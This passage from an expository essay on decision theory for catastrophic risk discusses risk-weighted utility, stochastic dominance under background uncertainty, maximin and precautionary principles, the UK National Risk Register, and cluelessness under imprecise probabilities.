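| A billion years of misery for ten billion people | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million |

An imaginary Happy Future Fund can lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. The expected gain is about a billion happy years, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. But the risk-averse weights make the miserable future count 2,000 times as much as the happy one, so the Fund's work is worth about minus 18 million years. The work of a Quiet End Foundation, which seeks humanity's painless extinction, has a positive value of about the same size. Pettigrew finds the same ranking with r(p) = p^1.5, a milder risk aversion under which a 50% chance of 100 is worth about 35.

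Pettigrew then argues that the conclusion may apply even to donors who are not averse to risk. In his example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous section, and the leader has no time to consult them. Five would want to go on, and three are cautious enough to want to go down. Pettigrew thinks she should take them down, because people who choose for others, and might harm them, should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more cautious. Donors also choose for others, most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too.

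Pettigrew says he does not know what to conclude from this result, and he does not recommend that anyone fund extinction. He expects many readers to take the result as a refutation of the moral assumptions behind it. One assumption is that only the total of happiness and misery matters, which excludes any separate rule against ending everyone's lives.

The ranking does not depend on the probability of extinction, but it does depend on the probability of the miserable future. With r(p) = p², the Fund comes out ahead if that probability is below about 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two figures. The Fund also comes out ahead if the happy future is sufficiently more valuable than Pettigrew assumed, perhaps because of its art and science. It would have to be about three times as valuable with r(p) = p^1.5 and about 900 times as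 valuable with r(p) = p². The Fund could also spend some of its money on making the future better instead of merely longer. Pettigrew grants that if both charities did this, it would quickly win over mildly risk-averse donors, though not more cautious ones.

Others object to any use of risk aversion in moral choices because it can override what everybody wants. Suppose Ann is neutral about risk and Bob is slightly averse to it. Under one policy, Ann has an even chance of gaining 12 or losing 8, and Bob gets nothing. Under the other, Bob faces that gamble and Ann gets 1. Both prefer the first policy, but their combined total is always one higher under the second, so the second is better by the risk-weighted rule. Pettigrew answers that the second is also better by expected value, when applied to the total.

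Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that people should consider each decision as part of the whole series it belongs to, and that all but the most risk-averse would then want to maximise expected value every time. With r(p) = p², a sure 30 is better than a half chance of 100. But over 100 independent choices, always taking the sure option gives 3,000, while always taking the gamble is worth about 4,700 under the same risk-averse rule. The argument is good when applied to ordinary charity but has less force for extinction, because donations that all depend on the same future succeed or fail together and do not average out.

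### Stochastic dominance and background uncertainty

Bounded utility, Buchak's theory and tail discounting with its tie-breaker conflict with each other, but all three forbid choosing a stochastically dominated option. Rules that discard improbable states or outcomes can permit it. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) asks what would follow if avoiding dominated options were the only requirement, so that a person could rationally choose any undominated option.

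The requirement to reject stochastically dominated options is hard to dispute, because the dominating option is at least as likely to reach any given level of value. The main doubts concern outcomes that nobody can rank. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two such prizes goes into the left-hand box and which into the right, and someone then adds a dollar to the left. The left-hand box dominates, since it offers the same chance of each prize plus a dollar. Yet however the coin landed, the left-hand prize plus a dollar may be no better than the right-hand prize. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend choosing the left-hand box.

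Taken alone, the requirement seems far too weak, because it allows someone to save one life for certain instead of taking a 50% chance of saving ten. Tarsney found that it becomes much more demanding when people are unsure how good the rest of the world is.

Suppose an action has an even chance of saving two lives and an even chance of causing one death. It does not dominate doing nothing, which is certain to avoid a loss. Now suppose that someone cares about the total number of good lives in the world, and does not know how many there are. Pick any target for the total. The gamble can help to reach it if the rest of the world falls one or two lives short, and can spoil it only if the rest of the world reaches the target with nothing to spare. If each of these three totals has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the gamble raises the chance of reaching the target by

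(½ × 2/1,000) − (½ × 1/1,000) = 0.05 percentage points.

If something similar is true for every target, the gamble dominates doing nothing. This condition fails if the uncertainty follows a bell curve, because far below the average each total is many times as likely as the one just below it. It holds if the probabilities shrink no faster than exponentially in the tails and are spread widely enough. The double exponential, a standard distribution of this kind, is wide enough if the middle half of its probability spans six lives.

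Tarsney proves that, with tails like these, any option with a higher expected value dominates its rival once background uncertainty is large enough compared with the stakes of the choice. People who have bounded utility, discount tails or follow Buchak's theory must then all choose as if they were maximising expected value. Tarsney also proves that a gamble with a chance *p* of success cannot raise the probability of reaching any target by more than *p*, however large the prize. A sure benefit raises the probability of reaching some target by a fixed amount, so the gamble cannot dominate if *p* is smaller than that amount.

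Doubts about prehistoric fish can affect where a donor should send money today, even though the fish do not count in favour of either option. Because of this uncertainty, a donor who prefers the safe option accepts a lower chance of reaching any given total. That preference is hard to justify for anyone who cares about the total, but easier to justify for someone who cares only about the difference that their own donation makes.

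The second result can be used to test the $3,500 donation. Let *R* be the width, in lives, of the middle half of the donor's probability distribution for the value of the rest of the world. Saving one life helps reach a target only if the rest of the world would fall exactly one life short, and the probability of that is at most roughly 1/*R*. So the donation to biosecurity dominates only if its chance of success is above about 1/*R*. The table shows how large *R* has to be. Its second row uses Benjamin Todd's more optimistic estimate that $100 billion could lower extinction risk by one percentage point.

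| Chance that $3,500 prevents extinction | *R* needed if survival guarantees a vast future | *R* needed if survival has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 trillion | 7 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 in 3 billion (Todd) | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹¹ |

If only past humans count, *R* is probably in the billions, and the donation does not clearly dominate on any of these estimates. If other vertebrates count too, *R* is harder to estimate, because the number that have ever lived is uncertain by several orders of magnitude and nobody knows whether their lives were good on average. Counting each vertebrate as at least one ten-thousandth of a human, Tarsney arrives at a lower bound for *R* of around 10¹⁴, which is enough for the donation to dominate in three of the four cells. He thinks the donation probably dominates, because even a 1 in 100 credence in Todd's estimate would raise the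 donation's chance of success above the threshold.

The calculation requires the value of the rest of the world to be independent of what is at stake in the choice, which is doubtful. A donor who is unsure what makes a being conscious is unsure both whether past fish were conscious and whether future simulated minds would be. The value of the fish and the value of the simulated minds may therefore be correlated, a case Tarsney's proof does not cover.

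Background uncertainty could also overturn Pettigrew's conclusion, since Buchak's theory never permits a dominated option. In his model, the Fund's expected benefit is about 100 times its expected harm. If the background uncertainty had a double exponential distribution, the Fund would dominate doing nothing if *R* were about 6 × 10¹⁸ happy years, or 6 × 10¹⁶ century-long lives. This is hundreds of times Tarsney's lower bound, so uncertainty about past animals may not be enough. But someone who thinks millions of other galaxies might be inhabited could easily be that uncertain.

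Dominance and expected value disagree when the chance of success is very small compared with the sacrifice. In Tarsney's example, anyone might be an asymptomatic carrier of a new pathogen that could end humanity. Suppose that never going to a restaurant again would deprive someone of a hundredth of the value of a life. If *R* is 10¹⁴, dominance requires this sacrifice only if it has more than about a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of preventing extinction. Expected value, with Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives, requires it at any chance above 1 in 10⁵⁴. At probabilities in between, dominance permits the person to keep going to restaurants.

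## Worst-case rules and the precautionary principle

In the restaurant example, the answer depends on whether the chance of preventing extinction is closer to 1 in 10¹⁶ or 1 in 10⁵⁴, and nobody can measure chances that small. Maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, avoids this problem because it uses only a ranking of the outcomes and no probabilities.

### Allowing or banning a technology

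Suppose a government has to allow or ban a new technology that would be useful if it is safe but might cause a catastrophe.

| | Technology is safe | Technology causes a catastrophe | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | +50 | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Ban | −10 | −10 | **−10** |

Maximin favours the ban whether the chance of catastrophe is one in two or one in a trillion. Someone who maximises expected value would allow the technology if the chance were below about 1 in 16,700, where the expected loss equals the 60 units that a safe technology is worth over a ban.

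Now suppose that a natural pandemic might do as much damage as the technology, and that only the technology could stop it.

| | Technology is safe, no pandemic | Technology causes a catastrophe | Technology is safe, pandemic comes | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | +50 | −1,000,000 | +50 | **−1,000,000** |
| Ban | −10 | −10 | −1,000,010 | −1,000,010 |

Maximin now favours the technology, because a society that bans it loses 10 units and still suffers the pandemic. If the pandemic were 20 units milder, the rule would favour the ban again. Its choice would be the same whether the technology were a thousand times as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, or the reverse. Kavka rejected maximin for the same reason in the case of nuclear deterrence.

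Bostrom argued in 2002 that extinction is a possible outcome of every option, because nobody can rule it out whatever humanity does. For example, a change in the vacuum of space might have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach the Earth at any moment. If extinction is the worst outcome of every option, choosing by maximin means choosing the option that would be best if extinction were about to happen. Bostrom concluded that, under maximin, everyone should "start partying as if there were no tomorrow".

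A general ban on new technology does no better. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so he argues that humanity has no chance of avoiding one without technology.

Supporters of maximin can sensibly reply that a collapsing vacuum is too far-fetched to count. But they then have to decide which possibilities are too far-fetched, which is hard to do without judging how probable they are.

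### Harsanyi's objection

The best-known use of maximin is in political philosophy. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their own position in it should protect themselves against ending up in the worst one.

The economist John Harsanyi replied in 1975 that it is irrational to let one very unlikely outcome settle a decision. In his example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The plane might crash, so anyone following maximin would take the dull job. Following the rule consistently would also mean never crossing a street. Harsanyi thought people should instead form the best probabilities they can and maximise expected utility.

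Maximin can lead to a bad choice even when nothing terrible is at stake. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. If the better result has a 99 per cent chance in each case, the expected value is 6.99 for the first option and 14.9 for the second.

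Harsanyi's example is convincing partly because accident records provide a good estimate of the risk of flying. It shows that people should not ignore probabilities they know, but it does not show what they should do when any estimate would be little more than a guess.

### What the precautionary principle requires

Governments seldom adopt maximin by name, but many have endorsed the precautionary principle. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, date its first major appearance in a treaty to 1987, when the countries around the North Sea applied it to pollutants. Its supporters wanted to avoid repeating cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of harm until it was too late to prevent much of it. Two versions are especially well known:

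- **Rio Declaration (1992):** where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.
- **Wingspread statement (1998):** when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. Those who propose the activity bear the burden of proof.

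The Rio version only rules out citing scientific uncertainty as a reason for not taking precautions. Turner and Hartzell point out that a company that takes no precautions complies with it, as long as the company does not give that reason. The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks this kind of principle still has some force, because it counts against any decision method that leads to inaction whenever probabilities are missing, such as a cost–benefit analysis that requires them.

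The Wingspread version requires more, but it does not specify who must act, how much precaution is enough, or what to do when protecting health conflicts with protecting the environment. For example, genetically modified crops might feed hungry people but also damage ecosystems.

Some philosophers apply the precautionary principle to evidence instead of action, so that regulators need less evidence to treat something as dangerous than to treat it as safe. Jonas proposed an early version of this idea when he gave priority to bad forecasts. Critics object that applying the principle to evidence would distort science. A common answer is that scientists and regulators have different aims, so a regulator can act on a warning that a scientist should not yet believe.

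The cautious option is not always clear. In a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The death of the lake would be a loss of 12, and the chemical would harm animals that drink the water, a loss of 5. Treating the lake would therefore lose 17 if the lake died anyway, while doing nothing would lose at most 12. Maximin recommends doing nothing, and Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice. Someone who takes precaution to mean acting early to prevent harm would probably treat the lake, as would someone who followed minimax regret, another rule that needs no probabilities.

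### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepted that maximin is a poor general rule and asked when it is reasonable. In a 2006 paper he adapted conditions that Rawls had set out. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises them, maximin is appropriate when:

- the decision-makers have no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very unreliable ones;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would guarantee;
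- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- all the outcomes considered are realistic.

The guaranteed minimum also has to be acceptable. Gardiner gives the example of insurance, where people pay a sum they will not greatly miss to avoid a loss they could not bear.

In the technology example, these conditions support the ban in the first table if nobody knows the chance of catastrophe and people care little about the 60 units. In the second table, a ban no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum, so the principle does not apply. This is better than plain maximin, under which a 10-unit difference decides between two catastrophes, but it leaves the government without an answer.

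Climate change was Gardiner's main application. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (2004), he had already tested it against three of the conditions. Some predicted outcomes are catastrophic and therefore unacceptable. The probabilities of abrupt changes, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, were unknown. Stabilising emissions would mean giving up gains estimated at 2 per cent of world production. Gardiner quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that a loss of this size would delay a doubling of American income per person from 2060 to 2062.

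The condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy. Gardiner suggested that people care little about the 2 per cent "at least relative to the possibly catastrophic costs". But almost anything is small relative to a catastrophe, so on this reading the condition excludes very little. If the condition instead means that people would hardly miss the money, it may hold for rich countries but not for people who are already short of food or electricity. The economist Jonathan Aldred proposes a stricter reading, in which some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. This removes the need to measure the gains, but it doesn't help us choose when every option carries some chance of such an outcome.

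The last problem is central to Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*. They point out that Rawls designed an imaginary choice between two well-defined options, one of which was certain to be tolerable. Climate policy has no single decision-maker, and an ambitious programme in one country might only move polluting industries to another. Nobody knows in enough detail what a working global energy system without fossil fuels would look like, or how to build one in time, and some measures may carry catastrophic risks themselves. Steigleder and colleagues conclude that climate ethics should give up this kind of principle and compare the risks of different policies. Their argument shows that Gardiner's conditions cannot select a detailed climate policy, but not that continuing to emit is as safe as cutting emissions, and the conditions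 could still support the cheaper cuts.

Preventing climate change also differs from insuring oneself, because the people who pay for it are mostly not the people who would suffer from climate change. Catriona McKinnon therefore defends precaution as a matter of justice. She argues that the worst result of acting is wasted money, while the worst result of not acting is a world where survival is very difficult. The worst-off people would be far worse off in the second case, and she thinks justice forbids risking it.

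An argument like McKinnon's could apply even if the probabilities were known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) similarly argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than aversion to unknown probabilities. Buchak's risk-weighted formula shows how the two rules are related. If r(p) is zero for every probability below 1, every term except the worst outcome disappears, and the result is maximin. A less extreme function gives the worst case extra weight without ignoring the other outcomes. This seems a more promising way to express caution because it does not require a sharp line between known and unknown probabilities, though someone still has to choose the function.

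### Manson's comparison with Pascal

Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic partly answers a problem that Neil Manson raised in 2002. Manson divided every precautionary principle into three parts: the kind of damage that triggers it, how much people must know about the link between the activity and the damage, and the remedy. He then combined the most serious damage with the weakest knowledge requirement. He named the result the "catastrophe principle". It calls for a remedy whenever, for all anyone knows, an activity might cause a catastrophe.

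Turner and Hartzell explain that Manson thought this principle repeats the mistake in Pascal's wager, which leaves out the possibility that some other god might punish believers. Similarly, any precaution might lead to a catastrophe for all anyone knows, so the principle forbids the precaution as well as the activity it is meant to address.

Limiting the principle to realistic threats blocks this argument, but Turner and Hartzell describe a new difficulty. The principle was meant for uncertain threats, and the more evidence it requires, the fewer of them it covers. Hopster (2021) likewise holds in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* that any plausible version has to specify when a harmful event is a real possibility.

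A threshold need not contradict Gardiner's condition about unreliable probabilities, because someone can be confident that a chance is above one in a million without knowing whether it is nearer one in a thousand or one in ten. The philosopher David Resnik instead proposes judging a threat by scientific criteria, such as whether it has a precedent and fits what is already known. Soot from burning cities passes this test as a threat to harvests, because people have seen volcanic dust cool the climate. The test's implications for a technology with no precedent are much less clear.

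### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to strong precautionary principles. If the mere possibility of harm to people or nature is enough to require regulation, it is also enough to forbid it, because regulation creates risks of its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that most versions apply only to serious threats, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This is a good defence of those versions, but it relies on comparing the dangers.

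In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein defended a narrower principle for catastrophic harms. Where officials can estimate probabilities, they should give improbable catastrophes their full expected value, which people tend to neglect, and may pay extra for a margin of safety. Where they cannot, it can make sense to eliminate the worst outcome. In both cases, they have to consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates.

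Suppose the technology in the first table is known to have a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. Maximin still bans it. Gardiner's principle does not apply, because the probability is reliable. The expected loss is about one unit and the benefit is 60, so Sunstein's approach would support a ban only with a very large margin of safety. If nobody knew the probability, both Gardiner and Sunstein could support the ban, but Sunstein would ask more about what would be lost by banning the technology.

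### Repeated exposure to ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, gave a different argument for precaution in a 2014 paper with four co-authors. They limited the principle to ruin, meaning harm from which there is no recovery, and to harm that can spread through a whole system. One co-author, the philosopher Rupert Read, later made the same distinction between global and local dangers.

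The argument is that a small risk of ruin becomes a large one when people take it again and again. If each exposure has a probability *p* of ruin and the exposures are independent, the probability of ruin after *n* of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each exposure carries an independent 0.1 per cent risk of harm, the chance of harm at least once in 1,000 exposures is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. After 5,000 exposures it is 99.3 per cent.

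Averaging across people can hide the danger of taking a small risk repeatedly. If 1,000 people each take a 1-in-1,000 risk of ruin once, on average one is ruined and the others keep their gains. But one person who takes it 1,000 times will probably be ruined and lose the chance of any later gains. Humanity is in the position of that one person. A government that approves each new technology because its risk is small may therefore be following a policy that ends in disaster, even though no single approval looks reckless.

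The calculation does not justify avoiding every risk of ruin, because it assumes that the risk stays the same with each exposure. If the first exposure carries a 0.1 per cent risk and the risk halves each time after that, the total never rises above 0.2 per cent, however many exposures follow. Whether people learn to make dangerous technology safer therefore matters as much here as in Thorstad's model.

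Refusing new technology does not end the exposure either. If natural disasters carried a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 870,000, one of the upper limits from the survival record, humanity would have a 68 per cent chance of dying out within a million years. Technology might prevent some of those disasters. The argument from repeated exposure therefore supports reducing the total risk, which will sometimes mean accepting a new danger to remove a larger one.

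Taleb and his co-authors applied their principle to genetically modified crops, which they thought could do harm that spreads worldwide. In *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, Read discusses a ruling in which the Philippine Supreme Court relied on the precautionary principle to stop such crops. The court set the ruling aside as moot in 2016. The formula cannot settle the dispute over these crops, because it does not give a value for *p*. If each exposure had a one in a trillion chance of ruin, 1,000 exposures would raise the total to only one in a billion. Someone who wants to ban the crops still needs evidence that the risk is large enough to matter.

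### The UK National Risk Register

The British government plans for emergencies with a modified worst-case method. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The July 2026 edition covers 95 risks, including heavy snow, terrorist attacks and pandemics, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

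For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate its likelihood over the next five years, or two years for deliberate attacks, and score its impact from 1 to 5. The method differs from maximin because likelihood affects which risks rank highest. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, in which up to half the population falls ill, has the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent.

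An internal guide to an earlier version of the method, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), explains how officials chose the scenarios. The department responsible for each risk drafted a scenario from evidence such as past events, data and intelligence reports, and expert groups reviewed the most wide-ranging risks. Using a reasonable worst case for every risk prevented officials from comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another. A scenario generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. An attack could also qualify if there was credible evidence that someone intended and was able to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable.

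That threshold would exclude the impact of a kilometre-wide asteroid, which has a chance of about 1 in 500,000 a year. Officials could also leave out a risk because a more likely one had similar effects. This is sensible for planning, since the same emergency shelters can serve after many kinds of disaster. They could also omit a risk because they had too little evidence to assess it. This is a worse reason, because it excludes the unfamiliar dangers for which Gardiner and Sunstein wanted a special principle.

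The impact scale does not distinguish among the largest disasters. A national power failure and a severe pandemic both score 5 in the 2026 edition, and an event that killed everyone could not score higher. The Register also concentrates on sudden emergencies. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) separately assesses 26 slower dangers.

The 2019 method assessed only single events. Assessors noted that low temperatures would make a fuel shortage worse, for example, but did not score the combination. The government commissioned a review of the method, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* describes its lessons. The report recommends studying how one failure leads to others and considering several scenarios. More scenarios would help because a plan for one pandemic may fail against another that spreads differently or mainly affects a different age group. The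 government adopted many of the review's specific recommendations in the next assessment.

The Royal Academy of Engineering also recommends giving less weight to likelihood and more to impact and preparedness. This is good advice for measures that help in many emergencies. A hospital needs a backup generator whether a storm or a cyberattack cuts off the power, so the chance of each cause matters little. But a space telescope helps only against asteroids and comets, so a government deciding whether to pay for one still has to ask how likely an impact is.

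## Deciding without agreed probabilities

Governments often have to choose between precautions while experts still disagree about the probabilities. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. Broad preparedness, such as spare hospital capacity, would certainly save 100 lives. A targeted measure would save 10,000 lives if one particular hazard occurred, and otherwise none. The government's advisers give estimates of the hazard's probability that range from 0.1 to 5 per cent, so the expected number of lives saved by the targeted measure ranges from 10 to 500. The targeted measure would save more lives in expectation only if the probability were above 1 per cent, and the advisers' estimates fall on both sides of that figure.

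The government could try to get a single probability by treating all the probabilities in the range as equally likely. Their average is 2.55 per cent, which makes the targeted measure worth 255 lives. But the advisers could have written the same range as "between 1 in 20 and 1 in 1,000". If every number from 20 to 1,000 is equally likely, the average probability is only about 0.4 per cent, and the targeted measure is worth 40 lives. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, points out that continuous quantities often have several natural scales like these. Treating all values as equally likely therefore gives no definite answer until someone chooses a scale.

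### Rules for a range of probabilities

The government could also keep the whole range of probabilities. An imprecise probability represents a belief as a set of probability functions that all fit the evidence acceptably. Each function gives every option an expected value, so the government needs a rule for choosing when the functions produce different rankings of the options.

| Programme | Expected lives saved at 0.1% | Expected lives saved at 5% | Largest regret |
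|---|---|---|---|
| Broad preparedness | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Targeted measure | 10 | 500 | 90 |

A cautious rule, Γ-maxmin, picks the option with the highest minimum expected value. It favours preparedness, which would save at least 100 lives on average, over the targeted measure, which would save at least 10. It would do the same if the top of the range were 50 per cent, where the targeted measure would save 5,000 lives on average. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, objects that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely does not require it. The rule can also require people to pay to avoid free information.

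Minimax regret uses both ends of the range. The regret of an option is the difference between its expected value and that of the best option available. The targeted measure has a regret of 90 expected lives if the probability is 0.1 per cent, and preparedness has a regret of 400 if it is 5 per cent. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the targeted measure. With only two options, this gives the same choice as using the midpoint of the range of expected values, 255 lives.

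Oddly, adding an option that minimax regret rejects can change which of the other options it selects. Suppose that a third programme would sell emergency stockpiles to pay for ordinary health care. It would save 460 lives if the hazard did not occur and lose 9,000 if it did. If the probability of the hazard is 0.1 per cent, the programme's expected value is about 450 lives saved, which raises the largest regret of the targeted measure to about 440. The largest regret of preparedness is still 400, and that of the third programme is above 500, so the rule now selects preparedness.

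A permissive rule, called maximality, allows an option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the range. Maximality allows both programmes. A stricter version also requires an option to be best under at least one probability in the range. The two rules can disagree about compromises. Suppose a third plan would save 40 lives for certain and another 5,000 if the hazard occurred. The stricter version rules this plan out because it is never the best of the three. Maximality allows it because neither of the other two is better throughout the range.

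Maximality can permit a series of choices that looks foolish. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, someone knows they will be offered two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and the second pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. If the person's probability for rain ranges from 10 to 90 per cent, each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in that range, so maximality allows them to refuse both. But accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. The cautious rule avoids this mistake if the person plans ahead.

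Many people make choices that no single probability can explain. In an example Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many would rather bet on red than on black, as if black had less than a one-in-three chance. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if black had more than a one-in-three chance. In both cases they prefer the bet with the known probability. Maximality permits this pattern and the stricter version forbids it, which Mogensen counts in maximality's favour. He argues that nobody has a clearly better rule, but doesn't insist that maximality is correct.

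### Why distant effects may not cancel

The advisers in the example at least agree on how many lives each programme would save. But in 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people are ignorant of nearly all the consequences of what they do. He used this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the morality of an act depends on its consequences. For example, Johann Kühberger, who directed the music at the cathedral in Passau, told his successor that he had once saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, a plainly good act had terrible consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

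Greaves thinks it is implausible that the effects of an act fade over time, as some philosophers have hoped. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which person is born. Everything that person does is then an effect of helping the old lady, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

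The good and bad effects of an act will not cancel exactly. Suppose an act has a million later effects, each independent of the others and equally likely to add or remove one unit of value. Most will offset each other, but the total will still be about 800 units from zero on average. With 100 million effects, the average distance is about 8,000 units, because it grows with the square root of the number of effects. The later effects can therefore easily outweigh a foreseeable benefit of one unit, and they are as likely to reverse it as to add to it.

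The unforeseeable effects of an act can still have an expected value of zero. Helping an old lady might lead to a dictator in the twenty-second century, but it is equally plausible that not helping her would. If the two stories deserve equal credence, they cancel in the calculation, even though the actual effects do not. Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

The reply relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Lenman rejected that principle, and the two ways of dividing the advisers' range show why an unrestricted version fails. Greaves answered that some restricted version must be true, since both everyday reasoning about coins and the interpretation of medical trials depend on one. Elinor Mason had argued in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that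 we cannot prove the principle independently but cannot make rational decisions without it. Joanna Burch-Brown argued instead in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) that people have reason to follow some patterns of action because those patterns tend to have better consequences than others.

"Complex" cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are reasons to expect an act's distant effects to be systematically good, other reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is distributing bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population may damage the environment, but it may produce more inventions. Foreign money for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing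 justifies treating them as exactly balanced. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes.

### Cluelessness about extinction risk

Mogensen combines complex cluelessness with maximality. He compares bed nets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, an American charity that arranges treats for seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that a charity distributing nets could do as much good as saving a young child's life for $757 to $3,197. But either donation might also change the probability of human extinction very slightly. With 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, a change of 1 in 10¹⁷ is worth as much as saving one child. Nobody knows even the direction of effects that small. If a reasonable set of probability functions includes one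 on which the nets do more harm than good in the long run, maximality permits a donor to give to either charity.

Mogensen doubts that donors can escape this problem by working on extinction risk directly, because there is little evidence that such work succeeds and little prospect of getting any. In Tarsney's biosecurity example, $3,500 lowers the probability of extinction by about 1 in 7 trillion, an expected gain of about 14,000 lives. But if the donor thinks the money might instead raise the probability by a tenth as much, perhaps because the research would draw attention to a dangerous technique, the expected value ranges from a loss of about 1,400 lives to a gain of 14,000. If the alternative is to save one life for certain, and we ignore that life's own distant effects, the cautious rule favours saving the life, minimax regret favours the biosecurity donation, and maximality permits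 either.

A vast future multiplies the possible harm of extinction-risk work as well as the possible benefit. If the stakes were 10³² lives instead of 10¹⁷, both ends of the range would grow in proportion, and the disagreement about whether the work helps or harms would remain. Claims that this work is overwhelmingly important therefore depend on showing that it is more likely to help than to harm.

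The simplest reply is that a rational person should settle on one probability function and maximise expected value. Greaves takes this reply seriously, though it doesn't seem to explain why such choices feel so uncomfortable. She considers several explanations, and the one she finds most promising is that the person has to act even though it is indeterminate which option is permissible. But she also notes that choosing a career, having children and going to war have the same structure, and few people consider themselves clueless about every such decision, so either the discomfort about charity is excessive or it has another source.

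Another reply is that the range need not be so wide. Not knowing the true chance does not always make a belief imprecise. The philosopher James Joyce imagines a coin of unknown bias, drawn from a collection in which every coin that favours heads is matched by one that favours tails equally. The coin's true chance of landing heads could be almost anything, but a sensible person would give heads a probability of exactly one half. Mogensen admits that he cannot prove that the evidence about charities requires a wide range, and that he relies largely on intuition.

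A donor could also adopt the stricter permissive rule. If bed nets do harm by increasing the population, for example, family planning is presumably better than either nets or treats. If the harm takes some other form, a different project might be better than both. Granting wishes may then never be the best option, in which case the stricter rule forbids it. Mogensen is not sure that suitable alternatives always exist, because family planning has uncertain side effects too. He is inclined to believe the usual recommendations of effective altruists, but says he does not know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty.

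These doubts apply more to some precautions than to others. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, which defends the expected-value reply for ordinary acts, mentions work to reduce existential risk as a possible exception to the view that long-term effects are unknowable. The exception is plausible for a telescope that finds asteroids, since it is easy to see how it might prevent a disaster and hard to see how it would cause one. It is less plausible for research on dangerous pathogens, which could prevent a disaster or cause one.

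### Possibilities that nobody has listed

A set of probability functions can represent disagreement about a hazard only after someone has thought of the hazard. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) reviews how analysts represent uncertainty, drawing on about 370 candidate publications. It treats "ignorance" as a separate category, in which people do not know the relevant outcomes or causes and so cannot specify even a plausible range of probabilities. The review found that probabilistic methods still dominate, although many methods assume that analysts can formalize at least some of their knowledge.

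Analysts can set aside some probability for "something else", but they still won't know what to do about it. Suppose the government gives a 1 per cent chance to a disaster that is not on its list. If spare hospital capacity would save 5,000 extra lives in that disaster and the targeted measure would save none, the expected number of lives saved by preparedness rises from 100 to 150. The targeted measure is then better only if the probability of its own hazard is above 1.5 per cent. But the figure of 5,000 is a guess about a disaster that nobody has described. Broad measures have an advantage against unforeseen disasters only if those disasters require a similar response to known emergencies.

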